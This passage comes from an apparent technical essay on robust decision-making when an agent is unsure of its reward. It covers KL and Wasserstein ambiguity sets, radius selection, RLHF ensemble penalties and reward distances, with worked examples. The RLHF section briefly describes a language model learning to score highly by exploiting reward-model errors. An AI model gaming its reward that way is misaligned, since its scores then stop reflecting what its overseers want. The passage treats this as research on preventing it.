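| 0 | **7.4** | 6.2 | 3 |
| 0.037 | 5.6 | **5.8** | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | **5.1** | 3 |
| 1 | −4.0 | **3.4** | 3 |
| 1.5 | −6.9 | 2.7 | **3** |
| 2.30 | −10 | 2 | **3** |

A is best up to a radius of about 0.031, B from there to about 1.30, and C above that. These two radii are the example's *break-even sizes*. The upper is about forty times the lower, so an agent that knew only the order of magnitude of the right radius could often choose correctly. At a radius of 1.30, the worst case for B puts a weight of 0.78 on $R_3$.

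The worst case over the ball equals the plain minimum once the radius reaches $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, and increasing the radius further does not change it. This is because putting all the weight on a candidate with nominal weight $p_i$ gives a divergence of $\ln(1/p_i)$, and $R_3$ has a nominal weight of one tenth.

For small radii, the worst-case value is close to $m-\sqrt{2r}\,s$, where $m$ and $s$ are again the policy's mean and standard deviation under the nominal weights. This is the subtraction formula from the moment set, with $\gamma_1=2r$. An agent using it would switch policies at radii of 0.037 and 2.37. But the ball contains every weighting of the list before the radius reaches 2.37, so the agent would still choose B at some radii where the exact worst case favors doing nothing.

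The approximation makes A look safer than it is. Most of A's standard deviation comes from one unlikely and very bad candidate, and tilting raises the weight of such a candidate faster than the formula assumes. At a radius of 1, the formula gives A a value of −0.9, but the exact value is −4.0. Tilting also separates A from D. Both scored 5.64 at a multiplier of 0.3, but at the corresponding radius of 0.045, the KL ball gives A 5.44 and D 5.90.

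### A radius from counts

Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, give a rule for choosing the radius from data. Suppose there are $m$ possible outcomes and $N$ independent observations, and the observed frequencies serve as the nominal distribution. For approximate coverage of $1-\eta$, the radius is

$$r=\frac{\phi''(1)}{2N}\,\chi^2_{m-1,\,1-\eta},$$

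where $\chi^2_{m-1,1-\eta}$ is the $1-\eta$ quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. For KL divergence $\phi''(1)=1$, so the radius is the quantile divided by $2N$.

The rule comes from a standard result about how far observed frequencies fall from the true ones. The error is typically proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, and KL divergence grows with the square of the error when the error is small, so the rule has $N$ in its denominator. Only $m-1$ of the weights can be wrong independently, because the last one is determined by the others, and each adds to the divergence.

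With 80 resolved cases and 95% coverage, the radius grows with the number of candidates:

| Candidates | Quantile | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.99 | 0.037 |
| 11 | 18.31 | 0.114 |
| 101 | 124.34 | 0.78 |

For three candidates the chi-squared quantile is exactly $2\ln(1/\eta)$, so the radius is $\ln(1/\eta)/N$. The agent in the example takes B if it requires more than about 91% coverage, and A otherwise. If the frequencies stayed the same, it would return to A at 95% coverage once it had 98 cases, compared with about 4,800 under Delage and Ye's constants. However, their theorem holds at the stated sample sizes, while the chi-squared rule is exact only in the limit of many observations.

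An agent with 101 candidates would need about 1,660 cases to bring the radius back to 0.037. Adding candidates therefore makes the agent more cautious about all of them, including the ones it already had.

The approximation behind the figure of 0.78 also fails with 101 candidates. Eighty cases can show at most 80 different candidates to be right, so at least 21 of the 101 have an observed frequency of zero. If each of them is sometimes right, the true distribution gives positive probability to candidates that have zero probability in the nominal distribution, so its divergence from the nominal distribution is infinite. No ball of finite radius then contains the true distribution, and the actual coverage is zero instead of 95%. This failure is unlikely with three candidates. If $R_3$ is right one time in ten, the chance that it is never right in 80 cases is about 1 in 4,600.

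Ben-Tal and his co-authors show that if a statistical model with $d$ parameters determines all the weights, the quantile needs only $d$ degrees of freedom. A two-parameter model of when each of the 101 candidates is right would reduce the radius to 0.037, and it could give positive weight to candidates that have not come up yet. But the agent would then depend on the model being right. Rahimian and Mehrotra report that one degree of freedom can be enough to bound the value of a decision, so a smaller radius is also possible without a model.

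### Is KL the right divergence?

Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, gave an argument for KL divergence that does not assume worst-case reasoning. They consider every rule that forecasts a decision's value as a continuous function of the observed frequencies. One such rule is the sample average, which for a fixed decision is typically too high about half the time, even with a very large sample. They require the probability of too high a forecast to shrink at least as fast as $e^{-rN}$ as the sample size $N$ grows, whatever the true distribution is, and look for the least pessimistic rule that meets this requirement.

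The answer is the worst-case value over a KL ball of radius $r$ with the arguments swapped, $\{q:\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,q)\le r\}$, where $\hat p$ is the list of observed frequencies. No other rule that meets the requirement gives a higher forecast for any decision or record. The result also holds for the decision the agent picks using the rule.

The proof uses Sanov's theorem, by which a true distribution $q$ produces frequencies close to $\hat p$ with probability of about $e^{-N\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\|q)}$. The swapped ball therefore contains the distributions that produce records like the present one with probability of at least about $e^{-rN}$. If a rule's forecast is higher than the worst case over this ball, the ball contains a distribution under which the decision is worth less than the forecast. If that distribution is the true one, records like the present one occur more often than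 the permitted rate of $e^{-rN}$, and the rule's forecast is too high on all of them.

Most earlier work used the ball around $p$ defined at the start of this section. Van Parys and colleagues object that it excludes distributions that could have generated the data, since an outcome with positive probability may not appear in a finite record. Under the swapped ball, a listed candidate that has never been right can get a weight of up to $1-e^{-r}$. With $r=0.037$ this is 3.7%, which is also the usual 95% upper limit for the probability of an event that has not occurred in 80 trials. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) gives the same chi-squared radius for the swapped ball.

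In the running example, the choice between the two balls makes little difference because all three candidates have been right before. With the swapped ball, the agent changes from A to B at a radius of about 0.026 and from B to C at about 1.08. The two balls differ in kind only at the extreme, where the swapped ball never quite reaches the plain minimum because it can't take all the weight away from a candidate that has been right before.

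The optimality result takes the desired rate $r$ as given, and for a fixed rate the ball stays the same size as data accumulates. To get a guarantee at a particular sample size, one can use the bound the paper proves on the probability that the forecast is too high, $(N+1)^m e^{-rN}$. Keeping this bound below 5% with 80 cases and three candidates requires a radius of 0.20, more than five times the chi-squared radius, though the agent would still choose B. With 101 candidates the radius would have to be 5.6, and the swapped ball would then let any single candidate take 99.6% of the weight.

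So the theorem is a good reason to prefer the shape of a KL ball when an agent has a long record of cases, but a weak reason when it has 80 cases and many candidate rewards.

### Wrong entries in the record

All of this assumes that the record is right. An overseer may settle a case wrongly, and more cases will not help if the overseer keeps making the same mistake. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, model such data by letting an adversary move up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the true distribution's probability anywhere before the sample is drawn.

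Their set has two parts:

$$\{P:\ \text{there is a } Q \text{ with } \mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,Q)\le r\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\le\alpha\}.$$

$Q$ is the altered distribution and $P$ the true one. The KL part allows for sampling error, and the *total variation distance*, TV, allows for the corruption. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which is half the variation distance in the table above. Chan and his co-authors prove that, whatever the data turn out to be, this is the smallest set for which the probability of missing the truth falls faster than $e^{-rN}$. Without corruption, the set reduces to the swapped KL ball.

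For the agent, the total variation part lets the opponent move a further $\alpha$ of the weight from a policy's best candidate to its worst. This lowers A's value by $20\alpha$ and B's by $5\alpha$, so even with no sampling error, A falls below B when $\alpha$ reaches 0.08. If as many as 8% of the entries could be wrong, the agent would not return to A however many more cases it saw with the same frequencies. A few percent of bad labels can therefore matter as much as having 80 cases rather than several thousand.

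Chan and colleagues also say that DRO's reputation for excessive caution comes from assuming nothing about the form of the true distribution. When they restrict their set to a suitable parametric family, it is never wider than a confidence interval based on a robust estimator that Peter Huber proposed in 1964. This fits Ben-Tal's count of parameters. An agent with many candidates may gain more from a sound model of when each one applies than from a better divergence.

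### A KL ball cannot lengthen the list

The most important limit of the KL ball is that it can reweight the listed candidates but never add one. If a candidate has a nominal weight of zero, giving it any positive weight makes the divergence infinite. Suppose the agent had thought only of $R_1$ and $R_2$. A is the best policy under both, so the agent would take A at every radius, and a larger ball would add no protection against $R_3$. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, make the same point about attacks on image classifiers and similar systems. An attacker can create inputs that were not in the data by altering existing ones, and reweighting the data cannot represent that.

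Ben-Tal's rule takes the list of $m$ outcomes as given, so its coverage guarantee doesn't account for outcomes missing from the list. This is often reasonable in DRO. The baker can list every possible number of customers in advance, even those that have not occurred. An agent whose concepts have splintered has no such list of possible rewards, and it may fail to think of the one that matters.

The agent could give every reward it can describe a tiny starting weight. The KL ball would then include them all, but it would barely let their weights rise. With a radius of 0.037, a candidate with a nominal weight of one in a million can rise to slightly less than half a percent. Raising it to 0.18, roughly the weight at which B overtakes A in the running example, would take a radius of about 2.0. This limit is an advantage over the plain minimum if the candidate really is that unlikely, because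 the plain minimum would let it alone determine the choice. But if the weight is tiny only because nobody had thought about the candidate, the ball limits its influence as if there were evidence against it.

Swapping the arguments makes the set too permissive. Chan and his co-authors note that the swapped ball includes distributions that put a weight of $1-e^{-r}$ on any possible outcome, observed or not. This is harmless over a short list of candidates, but over the space of all reward functions it lets the opponent put 3.7% of the weight on whichever function is worst for the policy, however absurd. If rewards have no lower limit, every policy's worst-case value is then minus infinity. Neither version accounts for how similar reward functions are, so neither can include a slight variation on a known candidate while excluding a bizarre function.

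### From the mean to the minimum

Researchers have recently applied KL divergence to uncertain rewards in language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers train a *reward model* to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model may learn to produce responses that get high scores because of the reward model's errors. A common precaution is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and lower the score of a response on which they disagree.

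Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the size of this reduction from a penalized form of the KL problem. The opponent may choose any distribution $Q$ over a response's reward $\rho$ but pays a price $\beta$ for each unit of divergence from the estimated distribution $p$:

$$\tilde \rho=\inf_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[\rho]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-\beta\ln\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-\rho/\beta}\big].$$

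This is the expression inside the dual formula, with $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$ and no radius. The result, $\tilde \rho$, is a single *effective reward* that can replace the ordinary score in training.

Earlier experiments with ensembles used three rules that are special cases of $\tilde \rho$. When $\beta$ is very large, the opponent can barely change the weights, so $\tilde \rho$ is approximately the ensemble's mean. As $\beta$ goes to 0, all the weight goes to the lowest score and $\tilde \rho$ becomes the ensemble's minimum. If the reward is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\tilde \rho=\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ exactly, which is the mean minus a penalty on variance.

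Among the three policies, the penalized form favors A when $\beta$ is above about 18, B when it is between about 0.43 and 18, and C when it is lower. Fixing $\beta$ is different from fixing the radius. At a radius of 0.037, the dual formula uses a $\beta$ of about 26 for A and about 6 for B. With the same $\beta$ for both, the opponent moves more weight against the policy whose expected reward it can lower more. Because $\beta$ is in units of reward, doubling every reward requires doubling $\beta$ to get the same decision, while the radius can stay the same.

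Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with ten reward models scoring a suspicious response. Eight give it a high score and two give it a low one. As $\beta$ falls, the tilted weights shift to the two low-scoring models, and the effective reward moves from the mean to the minimum. The variance-penalized mean is close to the effective reward when $\beta$ is large, but when $\beta$ is small it drops below the lowest score in the ensemble, which no weighted average of the ten scores can do.

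To see the size of the error, suppose the eight models give the response a 1 and the two give it a 0, so that the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16. With $\beta=1$, the exact effective reward is 0.70 and the variance penalty gives 0.72. But with $\beta=0.05$, the exact reward is 0.08 and the variance penalty gives −0.8.

Hahami and his co-authors warn that variance estimates from small ensembles are also poor. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of a variance estimated from $K$ models is about $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, or 71% for five models. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 models. They still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the finer features of the distribution are even harder to estimate and the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score.

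That advice suits reward models whose errors scatter around a common value, but it suits candidate rewards less well, because they tend to fall into groups when a concept splinters, as in the ten-model example. A single low score may then be the only sign that the response is forbidden under one of the possible goals.

The derivation also leaves the size of the set open. Hahami and his co-authors set $\beta$ equal to a coefficient that developers already use to keep the trained model close to its starting point. They say they do this for simplicity, and that the two play different roles and need not be equal. This leaves one fewer parameter to choose, but the choice does not depend on how often the reward models have been wrong.

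The opponent in this setup is also stronger than the one in the running example, because it can choose a new worst case for every response. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and the other scores them 0 and 1. The policy averages 0.5 under each model, so its worst-case value over the two models is 0.5. But the lowest score for each response is 0, so an agent that takes the minimum separately for each response values the policy at 0.

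## Sets defined by Wasserstein distance

A KL ball measures change by the ratio between each candidate's new weight and its old one, so a candidate that starts with no weight can never gain any. A *Wasserstein ball* measures change by how far the weight moves. The imaginary opponent can move weight to any reward function, even one that isn't on the list, but it can move less weight to a distant one than to a near one. This suits an agent whose list may be incomplete, provided someone can say how far apart two reward functions are.

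### Moving weight over a distance

Kuhn and colleagues describe the Wasserstein distance as the least cost of turning one pile of dirt into another, where moving a unit of dirt costs as much as the distance it travels. For distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$W(P,Q)=\min_{T}\;\mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim T}\,\|Z-Z'\|,$$

where $T$ ranges over all transport plans, meaning joint distributions in which $Z$ has distribution $P$ and $Z'$ has distribution $Q$. The distance $\|Z-Z'\|$ between two single outcomes is the *ground distance*. The Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ contains every distribution within $r$ of the nominal one.

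Suppose the baker has sold exactly 100 loaves on every recorded day. A distribution with demand of 100 on 95% of days and zero on the other 5% is a Wasserstein distance of $0.05\times 100=5$ loaves from her record. A ball of radius 5 therefore contains it, although she has never had a day without customers. Its KL divergence from her record is infinite.

More generally, moving a fraction $r/\rho$ of the probability over a distance $\rho$ uses up the whole radius $r$, so an outcome at any distance $\rho>r$ can get a probability of up to $r/\rho$. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, use such a two-point distribution to show that the worst case can be infinite. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, the moved probability adds $(r/\rho)\,\rho^2=r\rho$ to the expected loss. The opponent can make this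 arbitrarily large by choosing a more remote outcome, so the worst case is infinite at every positive radius. If the loss grows only in proportion to the distance, the added loss is a fixed multiple of $r$ however remote the outcome. A policy's expected reward is linear in the reward function, so the agent's added loss is limited in this way.

To find the worst distribution, one can again put a price $\lambda$ on the opponent's moves. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, states the result for nominal distributions with unequal weights. Written for payoffs instead of losses, it is

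$$\min_{W(P,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[u(Z)]=\sup_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\sum_j p_j\min_z\big[u(z)+\lambda\|z-z_j\|\big]-\lambda r\Big\}.$$

For each nominal outcome $z_j$, the opponent looks for another outcome $z$ that lowers the payoff by more than the penalty for moving there. The worst-case payoff therefore depends on how steeply the payoff falls with distance from $z_j$.

If every decision's payoff is equally steep, increasing the radius lowers all the worst-case values by the same amount and doesn't change which decision is best. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that this happens in newsvendor problems like the baker's. In the earlier example, loaves sell for \$5 and baking 100 of them earns her \$350 a day on average. Each loaf of lost demand costs her at most \$5, however many she bakes. With a radius of $r$ loaves, baking 100 has a worst-case value of $350-5r$ dollars, and it remains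 her best choice until the radius reaches 70, when she stops baking. With the moment set, she baked 130. A Wasserstein set makes a decision-maker more careful only when the careful option is less sensitive to the uncertain quantity.

### What coverage costs in many dimensions

To get a coverage guarantee, the baker or the agent needs to know how far a sample is likely to lie from the distribution that produced it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a bound that Fournier and Guillin proved. Let the uncertain quantity consist of $m$ numbers, with $m\ne 2$, and let $\hat P$ give equal weight to $N$ independent observations. Then for radii up to 1,

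$$\Pr\big[W(P_0,\hat P)\ge r\big]\le c_1\exp\!\big(-c_2Nr^{\max(m,2)}\big).$$

The bound assumes that extreme outcomes are very rare: for some exponent $a>1$, the expected value of $\exp(\|Z\|^a)$ must be finite. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $m$, on $a$ and on that expected value. (The case $m=2$ has a similar but more complicated bound.) Setting the right side equal to the tolerated failure probability $\eta$ and solving for $r$ gives the coverage radius

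$$r=\left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\eta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)},$$

which applies once $N$ is at least $\ln(c_1/\eta)/c_2$.

Halving this radius takes four times as much data when $m$ is 1, and $2^m$ times as much when $m$ is larger. If an agent has 80 resolved cases and its rewards depend on ten numbers ($m=10$), it would need 1,024 times as many cases, or 81,920, to halve its radius.

The factor $2^m$ arises because halving the gaps between points in every direction of an $m$-dimensional region takes $2^m$ times as many points. The gaps matter because a set of points can approximate a distribution spread over the region only if it comes close to every part of it. According to Kuhn and colleagues, even the best choice of $N$ points therefore approaches the true distribution no faster than $N^{-1/m}$.

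The obstacle disappears if the true distribution puts all its weight on a short, known list of candidates. The Wasserstein distance is then at most the largest distance between two candidates times the total variation distance, and the error in the observed frequencies shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ for any $m$. The dimension still matters if the agent wants coverage even when the right reward could be anywhere in the space, which was the reason for choosing a Wasserstein ball.

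Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using their own coverage radius in practice. The constants are so cautious that the ball misses the true distribution much less often than the tolerated rate $\eta$. The computed worst case can also remain a valid bound even when the ball misses the true distribution. The formula gives the same radius for every sample of a given size, although some samples contain evidence that a smaller radius would be enough. They instead recommend choosing the radius by resampling the data or testing it on held-out observations.

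Guo also calls the coverage radius pessimistic in high dimensions, and shows that the ball can be centered on any distribution, not just the observed frequencies, if its distance from the true distribution can be bounded with the required probability. An agent could therefore center its ball on a statistical model's predictions of when each candidate is right. In Guo's experiments on newsvendor and portfolio problems, learned and calibrated sets could improve reliability, but they did not consistently reduce the radius or improve decisions.

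### The portfolio experiment

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested how the radius affects an investor who divides her money among ten assets. They simulated the returns, so they knew the true distribution and could calculate how each portfolio would perform under it. Average returns rose from 3% for the first asset to 30% for the tenth, and risk rose too. The investor minimized her average loss plus ten times the average of her worst 20% of losses. The ground distance between two sets of returns was the sum of the absolute differences for each asset.

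They gave the investor 30, 300 or 3,000 observed returns, computed her portfolio for many radii, and repeated the experiment 200 times. As the radius grew, her true performance improved up to a critical radius and then got worse. Near the same radius, the share of runs in which the computed worst case was a valid bound on her true result rose steeply towards 100%. So in this experiment, a radius just large enough to make the guarantee reliable was also about the best for performance. They saw this pattern in all their simulations but could not prove it.

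The best radius shrank roughly like $N^{-1/2}$, much faster than the $N^{-1/10}$ of the coverage formula. With a hundred times as many observations, the radius shrinks by 90% at the first rate but only 37% at the second. To explain the faster rate, the paper first considers an investor with only one possible portfolio. The error in its estimated value shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$ in any number of dimensions. Her radius has to make up only for that error, which is much easier than covering the whole distribution of ten returns.

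The simulated returns were normally distributed, and each observation was a fair draw from the same market the investor would face later. An agent in a new kind of situation may have neither advantage. The experiment supports using a positive radius, but it gives little guidance on how large the radius should be when the resolved cases come from different situations than the one the agent faces.

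### Rare events with too much weight

A Wasserstein ball can also give a rare event much more weight than the evidence supports. *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows this in planning how much generating and storage capacity a power system needs.

In their small example, demand that renewable sources cannot meet is 1, 1.5 or 2 units with probabilities 0.35, 0.34 and 0.30, and 4 units with probability 0.01. Unmet demand costs ten times as much as generation. With a radius of 0.15, the opponent moves a probability of 0.075 from 2 units to 4, which uses up the radius because $0.075\times 2=0.15$. The extreme event's probability rises from 1% to 8.5%, and the planner adds 1.5 units of capacity, the most the example allows, instead of 0.5. The same move would use up just as much of the radius if the extreme event's original probability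 were 30%. KL divergence, by contrast, rises steeply when a small probability becomes several times larger.

Shen and colleagues therefore combine the two measures and require

$$(1-\beta)\,W(P,\hat P)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)\le r,$$

where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta=0.97$ they report that the extreme event's probability rises only to 4.79%, with the other settings unchanged. But the worst-case probabilities they report have a combined distance of only about 0.04 from the nominal ones. If the opponent could use the full radius of 0.15, the probability would rise to about 10%, more than in the plain Wasserstein ball. The improvement in the small example thus comes from a smaller set and not from the KL term alone.

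Their test on a standard network with five nodes is a fairer comparison because they sized both sets the same way. They drew many new samples from the nominal distribution and used the distance that 95% of them stayed within. The nominal probability of the extreme scenario was 2.2%. It rose to 15.0% in the plain Wasserstein set and to 7.5% in the combined one, and the plan based on the combined set included half as much storage energy. On later days not used in planning, that plan cost about 8.5% less in normal conditions. On extreme days the two plans left almost the same amount of demand unmet, 166 and 165 megawatt-hours a day. The plain set's extra caution gave no measurable protection in this network, although this is one comparison of two plans.

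The KL term also brings back the limit of the KL ball. Shen and colleagues prove that the combined set contains only outcomes that the nominal distribution already includes. Adding the term makes sense when the agent trusts its list and has good evidence that some candidate is rarely right. If the agent chose a Wasserstein ball to guard against rewards missing from the list, the KL term removes that protection.

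### The worst case for linear rewards

The worst-case value has a simple formula when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Suppose $f(s,a)$ lists $m$ measurable features of a situation and action, such as coins collected and distance travelled, and

$$R_\theta(s,a)=\theta\cdot f(s,a),\qquad F_\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t f(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad V(\pi,R_\theta)=\theta\cdot F_\pi .$$

The coefficients $\theta$ are the weights on the features, and $F_\pi$ is the vector of the policy's expected feature totals. The agent is uncertain about $\theta$, and its nominal distribution over $\theta$ has mean $\bar\theta$. The ground distance between two rewards is a norm of the difference between their coefficients.

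Every norm has a *dual norm*, $\|F\|_*=\max_{\|v\|\le 1}v\cdot F$, which measures how much a change in $\theta$ of length 1 can change the policy's value. Take any distribution in the ball, and let $\theta'$ be the coefficients to which the transport plan moves $\theta$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta'\cdot F_\pi]=\bar\theta\cdot F_\pi+\mathbb{E}[(\theta'-\theta)\cdot F_\pi]\ge \bar\theta\cdot F_\pi-\|F_\pi\|_*\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta'-\theta\|\ge\bar\theta\cdot F_\pi-r\|F_\pi\|_* .$$

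The opponent can reach this bound by shifting all the coefficients by a distance $r$ in the direction that hurts the policy most. So the worst-case value is the nominal value minus $r$ times the dual norm of the policy's feature totals. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove a more general version for convex losses, and Guo gives the corresponding formula for unequally weighted centers. Both results assume that the uncertain quantity can take any value. If some coefficients are impossible, such as negative ones, the true worst case may be better than the formula's.

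Suppose the nominal coefficients are $(1, 0.5)$. Policy G has feature totals of $(8,1)$, policy H has $(5,2)$, and doing nothing has $(0,0)$. The nominal values are 8.5, 6 and 0. With the Euclidean norm, which is its own dual, the penalties per unit of radius are $\sqrt{65}\approx 8.06$ for G, $\sqrt{29}\approx 5.39$ for H, and 0 for doing nothing. Bold marks the best choice.

| Radius | G | H | Nothing |
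|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **8.50** | 6.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | **4.47** | 3.31 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | **0.61** | 0 |
| 1.2 | −1.17 | −0.46 | **0** |

The agent switches from G to H at a radius of about 0.93 and from H to doing nothing at about 1.11. To choose H for good reasons, it would have to know the right radius much more precisely than it had to when choosing B with the KL ball.

A radius is too large to be useful once it reaches the length of the nominal coefficients $\bar\theta$, which here is $\sqrt{1.25}\approx 1.12$. The ball then contains a distribution whose mean reward is zero everywhere, so no policy can have a worst-case value above 0, the value of doing nothing. This holds for any policies and any norm.

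The investor had to invest all her money, so she could not choose to do nothing. At very large radii, the penalty dominates her choice. With her ground distance, the penalty is proportional to the largest share she holds in any asset. She minimizes that share by putting a tenth of her money in each of the ten assets, and her portfolio did approach equal shares in the experiment.

Because only mean rewards matter, the Wasserstein ball has the same effect as the set of all coefficients within $r$ of $\bar\theta$. Covering the true mean takes far less data than covering the whole distribution.

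### How far apart are two rewards?

This section has so far taken the ground distance as given. In most DRO problems the choice is fairly natural. The baker, for example, can measure a difference in demand in loaves. But the distance between two reward functions has no natural unit, and the choice of distance affects the decision as much as the radius does.

The simplest effect of the distances between candidates is to scale the radii at which the best policy changes. Suppose the list is fixed at the three earlier candidates, $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$. If every two candidates are at a distance of 1, policy A is best up to a radius of 0.08, B is best from 0.08 to 0.65, and doing nothing is best above 0.65. If $R_3$ is instead at a distance of 5 from the other two, both break-even radii become five times as large. An agent that knows its radius but not the distance to $R_3$ therefore does not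 know how much to guard against $R_3$.

The kind of norm matters too. For the policies G and H:

| Ground distance between coefficients | Penalty per unit of radius (G, H) | Choice as the radius grows |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 8.06, 5.39 | G up to 0.93, H up to 1.11, then nothing |
| Sum of the differences | 8, 5 | G up to 0.83, H up to 1.20, then nothing |
| Largest single difference | 9, 7 | G up to 0.94, then nothing |

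In the last row the agent never chooses H. The units of the features also affect its choice. Suppose we measure the second feature in units a tenth as large. Its totals become ten times larger and its coefficient ten times smaller, so every nominal value stays the same. But the Euclidean penalties become 12.8 for G and 20.6 for H, so the agent chooses G up to a radius of 0.66 and does nothing at larger radii.

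One solution is to measure distances in standard deviations. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the coefficients under the nominal distribution, the ground distance $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$ for a difference $v$ has the dual norm $\sqrt{F^\top\Sigma F}$, which is the standard deviation of the policy's value. The worst case is then the mean minus $r$ standard deviations, as for the moment set. Changing the units of a feature no longer affects the decision. However, the ball can add only rewards that differ from the known candidates in ways the candidates already differ from each other. For example, if all the candidates agree on some coefficient, its variance is zero and the opponent cannot change it at any radius.

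An ordinary norm also fails to reflect how similarly two rewards rank policies, which is what matters when rewards are used to choose between them. Multiplying a reward by 100 leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, but it moves the coefficients from $(1,0.5)$ to $(100,50)$, a distance of about 111. Reversing the sign of $(0.01,0.005)$ reverses the entire ranking, but the distance is only about 0.02. A ball built on such a distance may therefore exclude rewards that rank policies exactly as a candidate does, while including one that ranks them in the opposite order.

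Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on inferring rewards from behavior, covers a family of distances meant to fix this. He and his co-authors call them *STARC metrics*, short for "standardized reward comparison". They first remove the differences between rewards that cannot affect the ranking of policies. One such difference is *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Psi(s')-\Psi(s)$ to the reward for a step from situation $s$ to $s'$, where $\Psi$ is any function of the situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor applied to later rewards. Over a whole run, the additions sum to

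$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Psi(s_{t+1})-\Psi(s_t)\big)=-\Psi(s_0),$$

because each term cancels part of the next. Every policy that starts from $s_0$ therefore gains or loses the same amount. Another harmless difference is to shift reward among the situations an action may lead to without changing the action's expected reward.

The method replaces each reward $R$ with a standard version $c(R)$, which is the same for all rewards that differ only in these two ways. It then divides by the size of $c(R)$, so that multiplying a reward by 100 has no effect, and measures the distance between the results:

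$$d(R,R')=\left\|\frac{c(R)}{\|c(R)\|}-\frac{c(R')}{\|c(R')\|}\right\|.$$

(A reward with $c(R)=0$, which gives all policies the same value, is left unchanged.) This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the same norm is used throughout, a reward and its opposite are always at the maximum distance of 2. STARC metrics also give upper and lower bounds on regret. When two rewards are close, switching to a policy that does better under one cannot make the result much worse under the other, relative to the range between the best and the worst policy. When they are far apart, at least one such switch causes a large loss.

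These properties make STARC a sensible way to compare rewards, but an agent cannot use it unmodified as the ground distance. $R_3$ and $100R_3$ are at distance zero, so the opponent can replace one with the other even at a radius of zero. Policy A is worth −10 under $R_3$ and −1,000 under $100R_3$, so the replacement would lower its mean from 7.4 to −91.6. Larger multiples would lower the mean without limit.

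The agent can prevent this by standardizing the candidates before calculating any values. Suppose it sets the value of doing nothing to 0 under every candidate and rescales each one so that the gap between the best and worst of the three policies is 1. A is then worth 1, 1 and −1 under the three candidates, while B is worth 0.57, 0.60 and −0.08. If all the candidates are at distance 1 from each other, A remains best up to a radius of about 0.22 instead of 0.08. The agent has become less careful because a loss of 13 under $R_3$ now counts for no more than a gain of 7 under $R_1$. Rankings don't show how much is at stake, so the agent needs another way to compare a disaster under one reward with a success under another.

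The distance between two rewards also depends on the situations in which they are compared. In the original CoinRun levels, "get the coin" and "get to the right" gave the same reward, so a distance measured only on those levels would be zero. The opponent could then move all the weight from one to the other at any radius, and the agent would be back to the plain minimum. The two rewards differ on the new levels, but to measure the distance there, the agent has to know roughly what those levels look like.

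Even then, the average difference between two rewards over many levels can be small when the difference in one level is large. A reward for collecting coins in every level except the next is almost identical to the coin reward on average, so a small ball can contain distributions that give it a lot of weight. But the two rewards differ completely in the next level, where the agent is about to act. A ground distance based on the largest difference in any level would put them far apart, but it would also put the coin reward far from a reasonable candidate that differs from it in a single unusual level.

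## Covering the decision instead of the truth

The coverage radii in the last two sections are large because the set must contain the true distribution in every detail, including details that don't affect any available decision. An agent that needs only a performance guarantee can use a smaller set, even one that doesn't contain the true distribution.

Suppose that $R_1$ is really right 48% of the time, $R_2$ 42% and $R_3$ 10%. These weights have a KL divergence of 0.034 from the nominal weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so a KL ball of radius 0.024 excludes them. Its worst cases are still valid, because none is higher than the policy's true value:

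| | True value | Worst case at radius 0.024 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.16 | 6.00 |
| B | 6.08 | 5.85 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

The ball doesn't contain the true frequencies of $R_1$ and $R_2$, but A and B each do nearly as well under $R_1$ as under $R_2$. Their values therefore depend mainly on the weight on $R_3$, which can be as high as 0.17 within the ball.

### One degree of freedom

In *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Henry Lam uses a statistical method called *empirical likelihood* to work out how small the ball can be. Suppose a policy has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ under the nominal weights, and its true value is $\mu$. The true weighting is only one of many that give the policy a value of $\mu$. If the ball contains any of them, the policy's worst-case value over the ball cannot exceed $\mu$.

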